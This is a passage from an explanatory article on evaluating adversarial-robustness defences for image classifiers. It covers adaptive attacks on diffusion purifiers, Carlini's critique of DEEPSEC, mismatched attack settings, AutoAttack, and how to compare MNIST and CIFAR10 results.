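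Measured accuracy can fall sharply when an attack takes the defence into account, even if the step count stays the same. One of the two defences that don't purify the image corrects the network's internal values instead. At ε = 2/255, it had 34.5% accuracy on images produced by 20 steps of PGD against the undefended network. Its accuracy fell to 9.5% under another 20-step attack that used an approximate gradient through the defence, and to 5.6% under Auto-PGD with the same kind of gradient.

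The number of steps alone isn't enough to judge how strong an adaptive attack is. Croce and colleagues used 1,000 steps against the self-supervised defence but only 10 against the energy-based one. At each of those 10 steps, they averaged the gradient over 200 random runs, which makes 2,000 gradient calculations per image.

Croce and colleagues' re-tests also showed that AutoAttack's default output can inflate measured recovery. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the classifier was already wrong. If a researcher attacks a robust classifier and passes the results to a purifier, most of the "attacked" images may be clean. For the contrastive defence, this kind of AutoAttack test gave 67.0% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD with 10 steps and 10 restarts and kept the unsuccessful perturbations, accuracy was 63.9%.

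The researchers had to process images for the contrastive defence in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened it. They also had to retrain the network for the defence that corrects internal values, because no trained version was public. They found that the best attack differed between defences, so a standard attack cannot replace one designed for the specific defence.

Researchers have since turned to diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps with a generative model. Computing the gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed it directly for DiffPure, a well-known defence of this type. Under PGD with averaged gradients at ε = 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR10 was 46.8%,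 27.5 points below the published figure, and AutoAttack succeeded less often than PGD. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), using exact gradients and 10 EoT runs, also found that DiffPure and a similar defence were less robust than originally claimed.

Later papers vary widely in how hard they attack their own defences:

- *ADBM* (2024) reports 200 PGD steps with 20 random runs per step and the full gradient, or 4,000 gradient calculations per image.
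- *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) follows Lee and Kim in using 200 steps on CIFAR10 and 512 images, because of the cost.
- *MANI-Pure* (2025) also uses 512 CIFAR10 images, but only 10 steps with 10 runs each. That makes 100 gradient calculations per image, a fortieth of the number in *ADBM*.
- *PurSAMERE* (2026) includes 20-step attacks on all test images and 200-step attacks on 1,000 of them.

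Some recent evaluations still use approximations. *NADD* (2026) averages over 20 runs but uses an approximate gradient where computing the full one is impractical. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, but uses it with full gradients so that the results are comparable with those for adversarial training. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reduces memory use so that researchers can compute exact gradients for defences with many random steps.

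Using more computation for the attack also shows whether a longer purification process improves robustness. In *ADBM*'s tests with full gradients, the number of denoising steps made no significant difference to DiffPure's robustness. With only five denoising steps, the 200-step attack required about as much computation as AutoAttack.

With a random purifier, the recovery rate also depends on how many runs must succeed. If the defence restores an image's label in 90% of runs, a single run will usually count as a recovery, but ten independent runs will all restore the label only 35% of the time. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes this difficulty in an attack on a diffusion purifier at ε = 8/255, where the purifier sometimes caused errors on images that the classifier otherwise got right. After 100 steps of PGD, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. The attack took two days on two A100 GPUs,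 even though this version of the defence used only nine diffusion steps.

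## Comparing studies that used different settings on the same dataset

A paper on a new defence usually reports its results beside those of older defences. Rerunning every older defence is a lot of work, so researchers often copy the figures from earlier papers, which may have used a different ε, iteration count or definition of success. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared their attractor defence with four detectors.

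*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) had tested three of the detectors on a single platform that runs many attacks and defences. The fourth, Trapdoor, comes from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan and colleagues, 2019). Shan and colleagues train a network to give a chosen label to any image that carries a secret pattern. Attacks tend to move images towards that pattern, and a detector recognises the activity the pattern causes inside the network.

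### Two sets of attack settings in one paper

Zhang and colleagues ran their own defence under both sets of settings, which they list in their appendix. The table shows the settings for PGD, with total step length (iteration count times step size) given as a multiple of ε.

| Source of the PGD settings | Dataset | ε | Iteration count | Step size | Total step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPSEC | MNIST | 0.3 | 15 | 0.05 | 2.5ε |
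| DEEPSEC | CIFAR10 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.01 | 1.5ε |
| Trapdoor | none listed | 0.3 | 100 | 0.04 | 13.3ε |

On MNIST, fifteen steps can move a pixel by 0.75, which is enough to cross its allowed range of at most 0.6. On CIFAR10 they can move it by only 0.15, less than the 0.2 width of a mid-grey pixel's range. For example, a pixel with an original value of 0.50 may take values from 0.40 to 0.60. If the random start puts it at 0.42, fifteen upward steps bring it only to 0.57. A quarter of random starts are below 0.45, and the pixel cannot reach the upper limit from any of them.

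This made no difference to the undefended CIFAR10 classifier, which PGD fooled on every image. It could matter more for a network that resists attacks, such as the one trained by Mądry and colleagues, which lost another 4.2 points when the attack went from 1.75ε to 5ε.

PGD runs for many more steps under the Trapdoor settings than under the DEEPSEC settings, but the Carlini–Wagner attack runs for fewer. The Carlini–Wagner attack repeats its search with different weights on the misclassification penalty. Under the Trapdoor settings, it tries 20 weights with up to 500 steps each, for a maximum of 10,000 steps. Under the DEEPSEC settings for CIFAR10, it tries 10 weights with up to 10,000 steps each, for a maximum of 100,000. The Trapdoor steps are larger, with a learning rate of 0.1 rather than 0.02, so the step counts alone don't show which version of the attack is stronger.

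*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) gives the same DEEPSEC budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR10. Carlini also points out that a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any image solid grey, which is true only if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the CIFAR10 budget is 25.5 grey levels, about three times the usual 8.

The Trapdoor list is harder to interpret because it doesn't specify a dataset or pixel scale, although Zhang and colleagues report results with its settings for both MNIST and CIFAR10. On the 0–1 scale, its budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the customary one for CIFAR10 and well past the point where noise makes most of the photographs unrecognisable. On the 0–255 scale, it is less than one grey level, which is too small to record in an image file. The list may also have been meant only for MNIST. Readers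 should check the scale in Trapdoor's own code before using the CIFAR10 results.

### Carlini's objections to DEEPSEC

Carlini argues that a perturbation budget should guarantee that the true label can't change, and that DEEPSEC's largest budgets, which go up to 0.6, are too large to guarantee this. At a budget of 0.6, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.6 and lower a white one to 0.4, and so can redraw any digit as any other in shades between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet DEEPSEC reports that attacks on MNIST succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, so the experiment must have been faulty.

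Some of the tests also used larger perturbations than the defences are claimed to resist. PGD adversarial training on CIFAR10 is claimed to resist ℓ∞ changes below 0.031, and an attack at 0.1 can't refute that. In the attractor paper, Zhang and colleagues report a baseline in which PGD succeeded on 100.0% of the images against an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, but they appear to have attacked it at 0.1 too.

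A more basic problem is that Ling and colleagues described their test as white-box, but made the attacked images on an undefended network and passed the same images to every defence instead of attacking each defended network directly. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters. PGD succeeded on every image when they ran it directly on their undefended classifiers. When they ran it on substitute networks with the same architecture but different training data, those images fooled the original classifiers 65.4% of the time on MNIST and 62.9% on CIFAR10.

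DEEPSEC's summary scores average over all the attacks, across different norms. Carlini works out that a score of 60% means an attacker who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45%, ℓ0 5%), then a random attack in that norm, fails 60% of the time. A defence that stops 80% of ℓ∞ attacks, 30% of ℓ2 attacks and 20% of ℓ0 attacks would score 54.5%. If the researchers added more ℓ2 attacks to the collection, the score would fall even though the defence hadn't changed.

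On CIFAR10, this average ranked an older and weaker form of adversarial training first. The PGD-based version was also at a disadvantage because Ling and colleagues had not reproduced it faithfully. They mixed clean images into the training, used a small network, and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 83. DEEPSEC's figures for "adversarial training" therefore don't measure the performance of the method of Mądry and colleagues.

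Carlini found mistakes in DEEPSEC's attack code but doesn't criticise the iteration counts. The table shows attack success rates on undefended MNIST networks. Zhang and colleagues used DEEPSEC's network and settings, with what they call the latest corrected attacks from its code page.

| Attack on MNIST | DEEPSEC as published | Carlini's check | Zhang and colleagues, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
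| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | 80.8% |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | – | 100.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | – | 100.0% |
| JSMA, up to 10% of pixels | 76% | 95% | 71.0% |

PGD still took 15 steps in the corrected version, so a fault in the code almost certainly caused the 17.6-point shortfall. A reader who saw only the settings might have blamed the low step count. JSMA's result fell slightly instead of rising, which suggests that its code still had a fault or that the two groups chose target labels differently.

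ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, an index page for the code, dates the last change to 21 May 2019, the same month as the critique. Corrections to the code don't repair figures that other researchers have already copied.

The published rates also had no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs would need to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Randomly picking 1,000 test images would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so most of the variation must have had another cause.

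### What happens when a paper quotes a faulty figure

Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun any of the four rival detectors. They copied the detection rates, then derived the overall attack-success rates from them. One of the detectors, LID, looks for attacked images by measuring how the points around an image are arranged. It caught 10.3% of the successful PGD attacks on MNIST, and the attractor paper gives an overall attack-success rate of 73.9%. This is the faulty DEEPSEC success rate multiplied by the share that LID missed:

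$$82.4\% \times (1 - 0.103) = 73.9\%.$$

If PGD succeeds on every image, as it does with the corrected code, and LID still detects 10.3% of the attacks, the share that succeed undetected rises to 89.7%. For feature squeezing, which detected 96.1%, the share rises from 3.2% to 3.9%. The error therefore makes LID look 16 points better than it should, but feature squeezing only 0.7 points better. LID's detection rate might also change under the corrected attack, and only a new run would show in which direction.

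The attractor defence let through 0.0% of the corrected attacks, so the faulty code favoured its rivals on this row. It therefore keeps its lead over LID in this test despite the error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DEEPSEC's figures may favour the defender. They measured the lead over LID against an attacker who ignores the detector, a setting they chose to match the published figures.

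The attractor defence paper handled the comparison with Trapdoor better, by rerunning its defence under Trapdoor's settings. For EAD, a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of all the pixel changes, Trapdoor's published detection rate on CIFAR10 was 95.0%. The attractor defence detected 97.2% under the DEEPSEC settings and 100.0% under the Trapdoor settings, so matching the settings widened the gap from 2.2 points to 5.

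Even with matched settings, the studies differ in other ways, because the Trapdoor figures come from Shan and colleagues' own networks and code. The PGD results can't separate the two defences, since both detected 100% of PGD's successful attacks. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* also reports that attacks designed with an outside collaborator to exploit Trapdoor's weaknesses weaken it. The quoted figures don't include those attacks, so they overstate how well Trapdoor resists an informed attacker.

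### Other mismatches that change a success rate

The same reported ε can mean different budgets, depending on whether it applies before or after normalisation. Suppose two CIFAR10 papers both report ε = 0.03. In the first, ε applies to images scaled to 0–1, so the budget is 7.7 grey levels. In the second, ε applies after the code has divided the pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, so the budget on the 0–1 scale is 0.0075, or 1.9 grey levels. Comparing the total step length with ε won't reveal the difference, because normalisation scales both by the same factor.

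Attacks with the same iteration count can have very different success rates if their goals differ. FGSM and the least-likely-class attack (LLC) each take a single step, but any misclassification counts as success for FGSM, while LLC targets the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. Against the undefended classifiers of Zhang and colleagues, FGSM succeeded on 80.8% of MNIST images and 88.7% of CIFAR10 images, compared with 7.5% and 13.2% for LLC. The gap was smaller when the attacks took several smaller steps. The iterative version of LLC succeeded on 67.1% of MNIST images and 100.0% of CIFAR10 images, while BIM, the iterative version of FGSM, succeeded on 100.0% of both.

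Another difference is what researchers do with images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of images correctly without attack and 45.8% under their strongest attack. If no wrong label became right by accident, one run gives three possible attack-success rates:

- 54.2%, if every wrong label after the attack counts as a success.
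- 47.5%, if the researcher leaves out images that were already wrong.
- 41.5%, if only new errors count but the total still includes every image.

The three versions give 10.7%, 9.6% and 9.5% on MNIST, where the clean accuracy was 98.8%. The choice of images changes the result by at most 1.2 points on MNIST, but by almost 13 points on CIFAR10.

Ling and colleagues filtered the images in another way, keeping only those that had already fooled the undefended network. Carlini shows that this reversed a ranking. Against adversarial training, the single-step attack LLC had a success rate of 39%, and its iterative version had only 16.3%. But LLC had fooled the undefended network so rarely that its rate was based on 134 images, compared with 1,000 for the iterative attack. LLC therefore fooled the defended network about 52 times, and the iterative attack fooled it 163 times.

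Success rates are also a poor way to score minimum-distortion attacks such as Sign-OPT, a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's final label and by design always finds an adversarial image. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images from each dataset and let the attacker see the results of detection and recovery. The success rate stayed at 100% with the attractor defence, but the average distortion rose from 1.38 to 8.04 on MNIST and from 0.102 to 0.251 on CIFAR10.

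The average Sign-OPT distance on CIFAR10, 0.251, also casts doubt on one of Zhang and colleagues' PGD results. With access to the recovered label, PGD succeeded on only 6.3% of CIFAR10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They don't name the norm of the Sign-OPT distances. If it is ℓ2, as in their other distance figures, 0.251 is tiny compared with 5.5, the largest ℓ2 change that budget permits. Most of the images on which PGD failed therefore very probably had adversarial versions within its budget.

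Average distances can also mislead when they cover different sets of images. Against the same version of the defence, the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate on CIFAR10 fell from 100.0% to 10.4%, and its average ℓ2 distance rose from 0.17 to 0.38. But the second average covers only the images on which the attack succeeded, presumably the easiest ones. The real increase in difficulty may be much larger, or the attack may have stopped too soon.

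When a study runs several attacks, the robust accuracy it reports depends on how it combines their results. Suppose attack A fools images 1 to 40 out of 100, and attack B fools images 31 to 60. Together they fool 60 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. Averaging their success rates of 40% and 30% would give a robust accuracy of 65%, and using only the stronger attack would give 60%, so both methods overstate it.

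### AutoAttack and how far published figures fall

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove most of these choices. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with the ordinary loss.
- Auto-PGD with a second loss, aimed at nine different wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, aimed at the same nine labels.
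- Square Attack, a black-box attack limited to 5,000 queries per image.

The white-box attacks take 100 iterations per run. With ten classes, nine targets cover every possible wrong label.

The second loss deals with networks whose raw scores are so large that the gradient of the ordinary loss vanishes. Write $s_y$ for the score of the correct label, $r$ for the highest score among the wrong labels, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores overall. The untargeted version is

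$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}.$$

If the three highest scores are 8, 5 and 2 and the 8 belongs to the correct label, the loss is (5 − 8)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so scaling up a network's scores doesn't weaken the attack. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

The choice of loss affected measured robust accuracy more than the step-size rule did. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on 43 networks with the same number of iterations for each loss, and measured an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and 48.53% with their own loss. Two papers that used the same ε, iteration count and step size could therefore report accuracies more than 5 points apart if they used different losses.

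Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10%. Some of those papers had tried to follow the published guidelines on evaluation.

The robust accuracy of individual defences has fallen much further. Mosbach and colleagues reduced that of logit squeezing on MNIST from 70.6% to 5.0%, and Croce and colleagues re-tested a purification defence on CIFAR10 and measured 33.7%, down from the reported 69.7%. If about a quarter of published figures are more than 10% too high, a lead of 3 points over another paper's defence is very little evidence of a better defence when each group ran its own attack.

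Two AutoAttack results with the same norm and ε are much easier to compare, provided both groups used the same version. Croce and Hein's introduction gives five restarts for each white-box attack, but their detailed description gives one run of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and nine targets for each of the other two white-box attacks. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it can miss many adversarial examples on defences that use randomness, such as diffusion purifiers.

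### Compare, rerun or decline

A reader can compare two published results for the same dataset as they stand, rerun one or both, or decline to compare them. The reader can use the following checks to decide.

1. Convert ε to the 0–1 scale and check the norm. If the norms differ, or the scale is unknown and the code is not public, decline. An average over several norms also can't be compared with anything else.
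2. Check how the attacker reached the defence. Images made on another network don't test the same thing as a direct attack, and an attack that ignores a detector doesn't test the same thing as one that takes it into account. Rerun the weaker test, or decline.
3. Convert the success rates into robust accuracy. For an untargeted attack that leaves out images the model already got wrong, robust accuracy is clean accuracy × (1 − success rate). A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% success rate therefore has 45% robust accuracy. A targeted rate against one label doesn't allow this conversion, and neither does a minimum-distortion attack without its distances.
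4. If only the strength of the test still differs, see which defence faced the harder one. Suppose defence A keeps 60% accuracy at 8/255 under a long attack, while B keeps 50% at 4/255 under a short one. B can't do better than 50% at 8/255, so the comparison favours A as it stands. If A had faced the easier test, its higher score would prove nothing, and both defences would need the same attack.
5. When rerunning, use the defence's original weights, the same images and the worst result for each image, and first try to reproduce a known figure with the attack code. Carlini found at least one significant flaw in every attack and defence implementation he examined in DEEPSEC. With accuracies near 50%, two separate samples of 1,000 images can differ by about 4 points through chance alone. If the original weights are not available, a retrained copy may be a weaker defence, and it is better to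 decline than to publish its score under the original name.

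## Comparing an MNIST result with a CIFAR10 result

Attacks usually need a much larger change to fool an MNIST network than a CIFAR10 network, but this does not necessarily mean that the MNIST network is more robust. After running a new black-box attack on both, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* that the MNIST network was more robust. Their attack starts with Sign-OPT, which uses only the label the network returns, and then undoes as many pixel changes as it can. They pointed out that the adversarial images for MNIST had a larger median ℓ2 distance and that the attack succeeded less often on MNIST.

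The attacks used 100 images per dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and counted as successful only if the ℓ2 change to the image stayed below a threshold.

| Dataset in Zhou and colleagues | Queries per image | Median ℓ2 distance | Success threshold | Attack-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 54.1% |
| MNIST | 8,000 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 82.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 4,000 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 77.1% |
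| CIFAR10 | 8,000 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 4.76 | 3.0 | 38.5% |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 1.25 | 3.0 | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 0.32 | 3.0 | 100% |

With 4,000 queries, the change was almost six times as long on MNIST as on CIFAR10, and the attack succeeded less often on MNIST even though the threshold there was three times as large. Morimoto and colleagues found a similar gap with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on other networks, measuring average distances of 1.40 on MNIST and 0.16 on CIFAR10. An attacker limited to a given ℓ2 change will therefore fool the CIFAR10 network more often.

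The ImageNet rows show why distance alone can't settle which network is better. At 4,000 queries the ImageNet median is more than three times the MNIST median, so by the same reasoning the ImageNet network would be the most robust of all. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the low ImageNet success rate to the larger space the attack has to search, and with 160,000 queries the median falls to 0.32. The MNIST and CIFAR10 medians were also still falling, so the ratio between them depends on when the attack stopped. It was 5.9 at 4,000 queries and 7.3 at 8,000.

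They also ran the attack with ℓ∞ distances, and which network looks more robust depends on the measure. The MNIST network looks more robust by median distance, which was 0.27 on MNIST and 0.035 on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 network looks more robust by success rate, since the attack succeeded on 69.4% of the MNIST images and 43.4% of the CIFAR10 images, with success thresholds close to the customary perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 0.03. Some of the difference in success rate may come from the query limits, which were 15,000 per image on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR10.

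### How pixel values alone can change robustness

MNIST and CIFAR10 networks are trained on different images, so nobody can hold the data fixed and compare only the networks. Ding and colleagues instead kept the training method fixed and varied the data. They changed the pixel values of each dataset while keeping the pictures recognisable, then trained new networks on the altered images.

To make MNIST more like photographs, they smoothed it. They replaced each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, then took the larger of the original and averaged values, which left the ink in place and added grey edges. They also made a binarised version by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. To make CIFAR10 more like MNIST, they pushed its pixel values towards the two extremes with the formula

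$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

At p = 2 the image doesn't change. At p = 4 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72, and it approaches 1 as p grows without limit.

For each version they trained one network normally and another with PGD adversarial training, using the settings of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy without attack stayed about the same across the versions, but the adversarially trained networks' robust accuracy changed significantly. Robust accuracy was affected even by changing the brightness curve of the CIFAR10 photographs, as a different camera or lighting might.

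The clearest numbers come from a training method that gives a provable upper limit on the share of images that any permitted change could make the network misclassify. On binarised MNIST, the limit was 3.00%, with 97.65% accuracy on unattacked images. On the original MNIST, the same method gave a limit of 37.70%, and on CIFAR10 the limit was higher still. Rounding grey pixels to black or white barely changes what a digit looks like, so the two MNIST tasks were almost the same. Part of the improvement on binarised MNIST may come from a tighter proof rather than a more robust network, since the limit can be looser on some data than on others.

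A small example from their theory shows how robustness can differ even when clean accuracy is the same. Suppose every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change a perfect classifier's answer only if the first pixel is within ε of 0.5. This is true for a fraction 2ε of images, or about 6% at ε = 8/255.

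Now suppose the label depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above 0.5. A perfect classifier still gets every unattacked image right, but the attacker can move every pixel a little in the same direction. Ding and colleagues show that the share of images open to attack is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2},$$

where d is the number of pixel values. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image and the same ε of 8/255, this is 92%.

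### How much the number of pixels explains

More pixels make the attack easier in the second example but make no difference in the first. With MNIST's 784 values, the guaranteed share in the second example drops from 92% to 68% at ε = 8/255. A larger image is therefore more vulnerable only if its label depends on many pixels that an attacker can change together.

Ding and colleagues also worked out two cases in which no classifier could do well. If images were spread evenly over all possible pixel values and divided into ten equal classes, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 would be enough to fool any otherwise perfect classifier on at least 94% of them, regardless of the number of pixels. If they were instead spread evenly inside a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, a change of 0.09 would be enough for 97%. Ding and colleagues suggest that CIFAR10 may be more like the ball, which could partly explain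 why it is harder to defend. But real images don't fill either shape evenly, and the paper's guaranteed result on binarised MNIST shows how far real data can depart from the theory.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tests the effect of image size more directly, using datasets with images at several resolutions. It reports the mean squared change per pixel value that untargeted attacks needed.

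| Image width in pixels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.000100 | 0.0000736 | 0.0000432 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.000149 | 0.0000865 | 0.0000566 |

Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on how the change is measured. The paper concludes that they are, and this is true per pixel. But the total ℓ2 length of the change increases with image size, which would suggest that larger images are harder to attack. From 64 to 400 pixels per side, the number of values grows 39-fold while the mean squared change on Food-30 falls only 5.6-fold, so the total length grows by a factor of about √(39/5.6), or 2.6. On VegSeed it grows by a factor of about 1.6.

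The difference in size between MNIST and CIFAR10 images probably explains only a small part of the gap that Zhou and colleagues found. A CIFAR10 image has 3.9 times as many values as an MNIST image, close to the fourfold increase from a width of 64 to 128. That increase in width reduced the typical change per value by a factor of 1.5 on Food-30 and 2.6 on VegSeed. Dividing Zhou and colleagues' medians at 4,000 queries by √d gives 0.050 per value on MNIST and 0.0043 on CIFAR10, a factor of 12. The comparison is rough because the datasets and attacks differ, but 12 is much larger than 1.5 or 2.6.

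### Whether the classes are closer together

Another possible explanation is that images of cats and dogs are closer to each other in pixel values than images of 3s and 8s are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured this by finding the nearest image with a different label for each image. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) made similar measurements on 10,000 images per dataset and included the ℓ2 norm.

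| Smallest distance between two images with different labels | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, within the training set (Yang and colleagues) | 0.737 | 0.212 |
| ℓ∞, from a test image to a training image (Yang and colleagues) | 0.812 | 0.220 |
| ℓ∞, among 10,000 images (Risse and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| ℓ2, among 10,000 images (Risse and colleagues) | 3.03 | 3.61 |

The ℓ∞ figures of Risse and colleagues are a little larger because a smaller collection is less likely to contain a very close pair.

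Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists for classes this far apart. Let 2r be the smallest distance between images of different classes. The classifier picks the class whose nearest known member is closest to the image. If an attacker changes an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

On CIFAR10, r is 0.106, more than three times the customary 8/255. The low robust accuracy on CIFAR10 therefore doesn't come from overlapping classes, at least among the images Yang and colleagues measured. The proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, though, because it assumes that the image belongs to a collection whose labels are already known. A new photograph of a deer may well be closer to a known horse than to any known deer. Yang and colleagues attribute the low robust accuracy to training methods, which produced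 networks that did much better on training images than on test images, with and without attack.

On MNIST, r is 0.369. Yang and colleagues list 0.1 as the typical MNIST budget, which is well below r, but the more common 0.3 is close to it. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) compares the same two values of r with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR10, and describes r as much greater than ε. That description fits CIFAR10 but not MNIST. Relative to the distance between classes, the usual MNIST test is harder than the CIFAR10 test, yet networks score higher on it.

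In the ℓ2 norm, the closest CIFAR10 classes are slightly further apart than the closest MNIST classes, so class distance can't explain why the ℓ2 change needed to fool a network is so much smaller on CIFAR10. Ding and colleagues examined class distance and the room the valid pixel range leaves for changes as possible causes of the differences they found, but didn't reach a definite answer.

### Four scales applied to one pair of results

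The customary budgets differ, so a reader might want a common scale for comparing them. One result from Zhang and colleagues is a good test case because it goes against the usual expectation that MNIST is easier to defend. In the version of their attractor defence that merges the classifier and the watermark decoder into a single network, PGD fooled the network on every image of both datasets. The detector then caught 75.6% of the attacks on MNIST and 97.7% on CIFAR10.

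Whether the CIFAR10 defence really did better depends on which test was harder, and four reasonable scales give different answers.

| Scale | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε itself | 0.3 | 0.1 | MNIST, by a factor of 3 |
| Largest ℓ2 change that ε allows (ε√d) | 8.4 | 5.5 | MNIST, by 1.5 |
| ε divided by r, half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | 0.81 | 0.94 | CIFAR10, by 1.2 |
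| ε divided by the median ℓ∞ change that fools an undefended network | 1.1 | 2.9 | CIFAR10, by 2.6 |

The third row uses the training-set distances of Yang and colleagues, and the fourth uses the medians of Zhou and colleagues.

We can't tell which defence is better on the first two scales, because the MNIST defence had both the harder test and the worse score. The last two scales favour the CIFAR10 defence, which let fewer attacks through even though it had the harder test.

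Equal ε is the right scale if the attacker faces a real limit on the change to each pixel, such as the rounding error in an image format. Equal ℓ2 length suits a limit on the total change. Both scales are based on the attacker's limits and don't adjust for how much harder one dataset is to defend than the other.

Dividing by class distance partly accounts for it, but the result depends on a single pair of images. Two badly drawn digits among 60,000 could change the scale for the whole dataset. The result also depends on the norm. Dividing the ℓ2 lengths in the table by half the smallest ℓ2 class distance gives 5.5 for MNIST and 3.1 for CIFAR10, which again makes the MNIST test harder.

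The fourth scale comes closest to showing what a defence adds, because it is based on how easily an undefended network fails on the same data. Its weakness is that the baseline medians in the table come from a black-box attack on networks other than Zhang and colleagues' own, and the attack had fewer queries on CIFAR10. More queries would shorten the CIFAR10 distance and make that test look even harder. Using Zhang and colleagues' Sign-OPT averages for undefended networks would also have this effect. If those averages are ℓ2 distances, the largest changes that PGD could make were 6 times the MNIST average and 54 times the CIFAR10 average, so the factor between the two datasets is 9 instead of 2.6.

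The choice of attack also affects which dataset looks safer. The table gives the share of attacks that both fooled the merged network and escaped its detector.

| Attack on the merged network | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| PGD | 24.4% | 2.3% |
| Momentum attack, untargeted | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Momentum attack, targeted | 4.6% | 20.9% |
| DeepFool | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| OptMargin | 21.8% | 29.9% |

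The ordering of the two datasets reverses again when the untargeted momentum attack is run on the original version of the defence, which keeps the classifier and decoder separate. The attack got past that version's detector on 0.0% of the MNIST images and 8.3% of the CIFAR10 images. Zhang and colleagues' stronger attack, which averages gradients, also escaped the merged network's detector more often on CIFAR10 than on MNIST. The large CIFAR10 advantage under PGD is therefore specific to PGD at those settings, not a general property of the defence.

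### Measuring the gain over an undefended network

If a study runs the same attack on its defended and undefended networks, a reader can compare how much the defense changes the result on each dataset, without needing the same ε for both. Zhang and colleagues did this with Sign-OPT, allowing up to 40,000 queries per image. In this test, they tried only to fool the classifier, not to evade the detector.

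| Average distance found by Sign-OPT | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1.38 | 0.102 |
| With attractors | 2.55 | 0.0925 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 0.91 |

The defended MNIST network was 28 times harder to fool than the defended CIFAR10 network, but this gap doesn't come from the defence alone, because the undefended MNIST network was already 14 times harder to fool than the undefended CIFAR10 one. Comparing each defended network with its undefended version is more informative. The attractors made the MNIST network 85% harder to fool and the CIFAR10 network no harder.

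The CIFAR10 ratio of 0.91 may not mean that the attractors did harm. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the distances varied between images, so a drop of 9% could be due to chance. The defence also relies on detection, which the ratio doesn't measure. The detector caught 99.6% of these attacks on MNIST and 94.7% on CIFAR10, with false alarms on 0.5% of clean images.

A ratio can also be high because the attack has stopped working. When the attacker also had to get past detection and recovery, the average distances were 5.8 times the undefended ones on MNIST and 2.5 times on CIFAR10. If the MNIST average of 8.04 is an ℓ2 distance, it is close to the ceiling of 9, so the attack very probably failed to find much smaller perturbations. The ratio of 5.8 therefore reflects Sign-OPT's difficulties more than the robustness of the MNIST defence.

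### Robustness curves and how they cross

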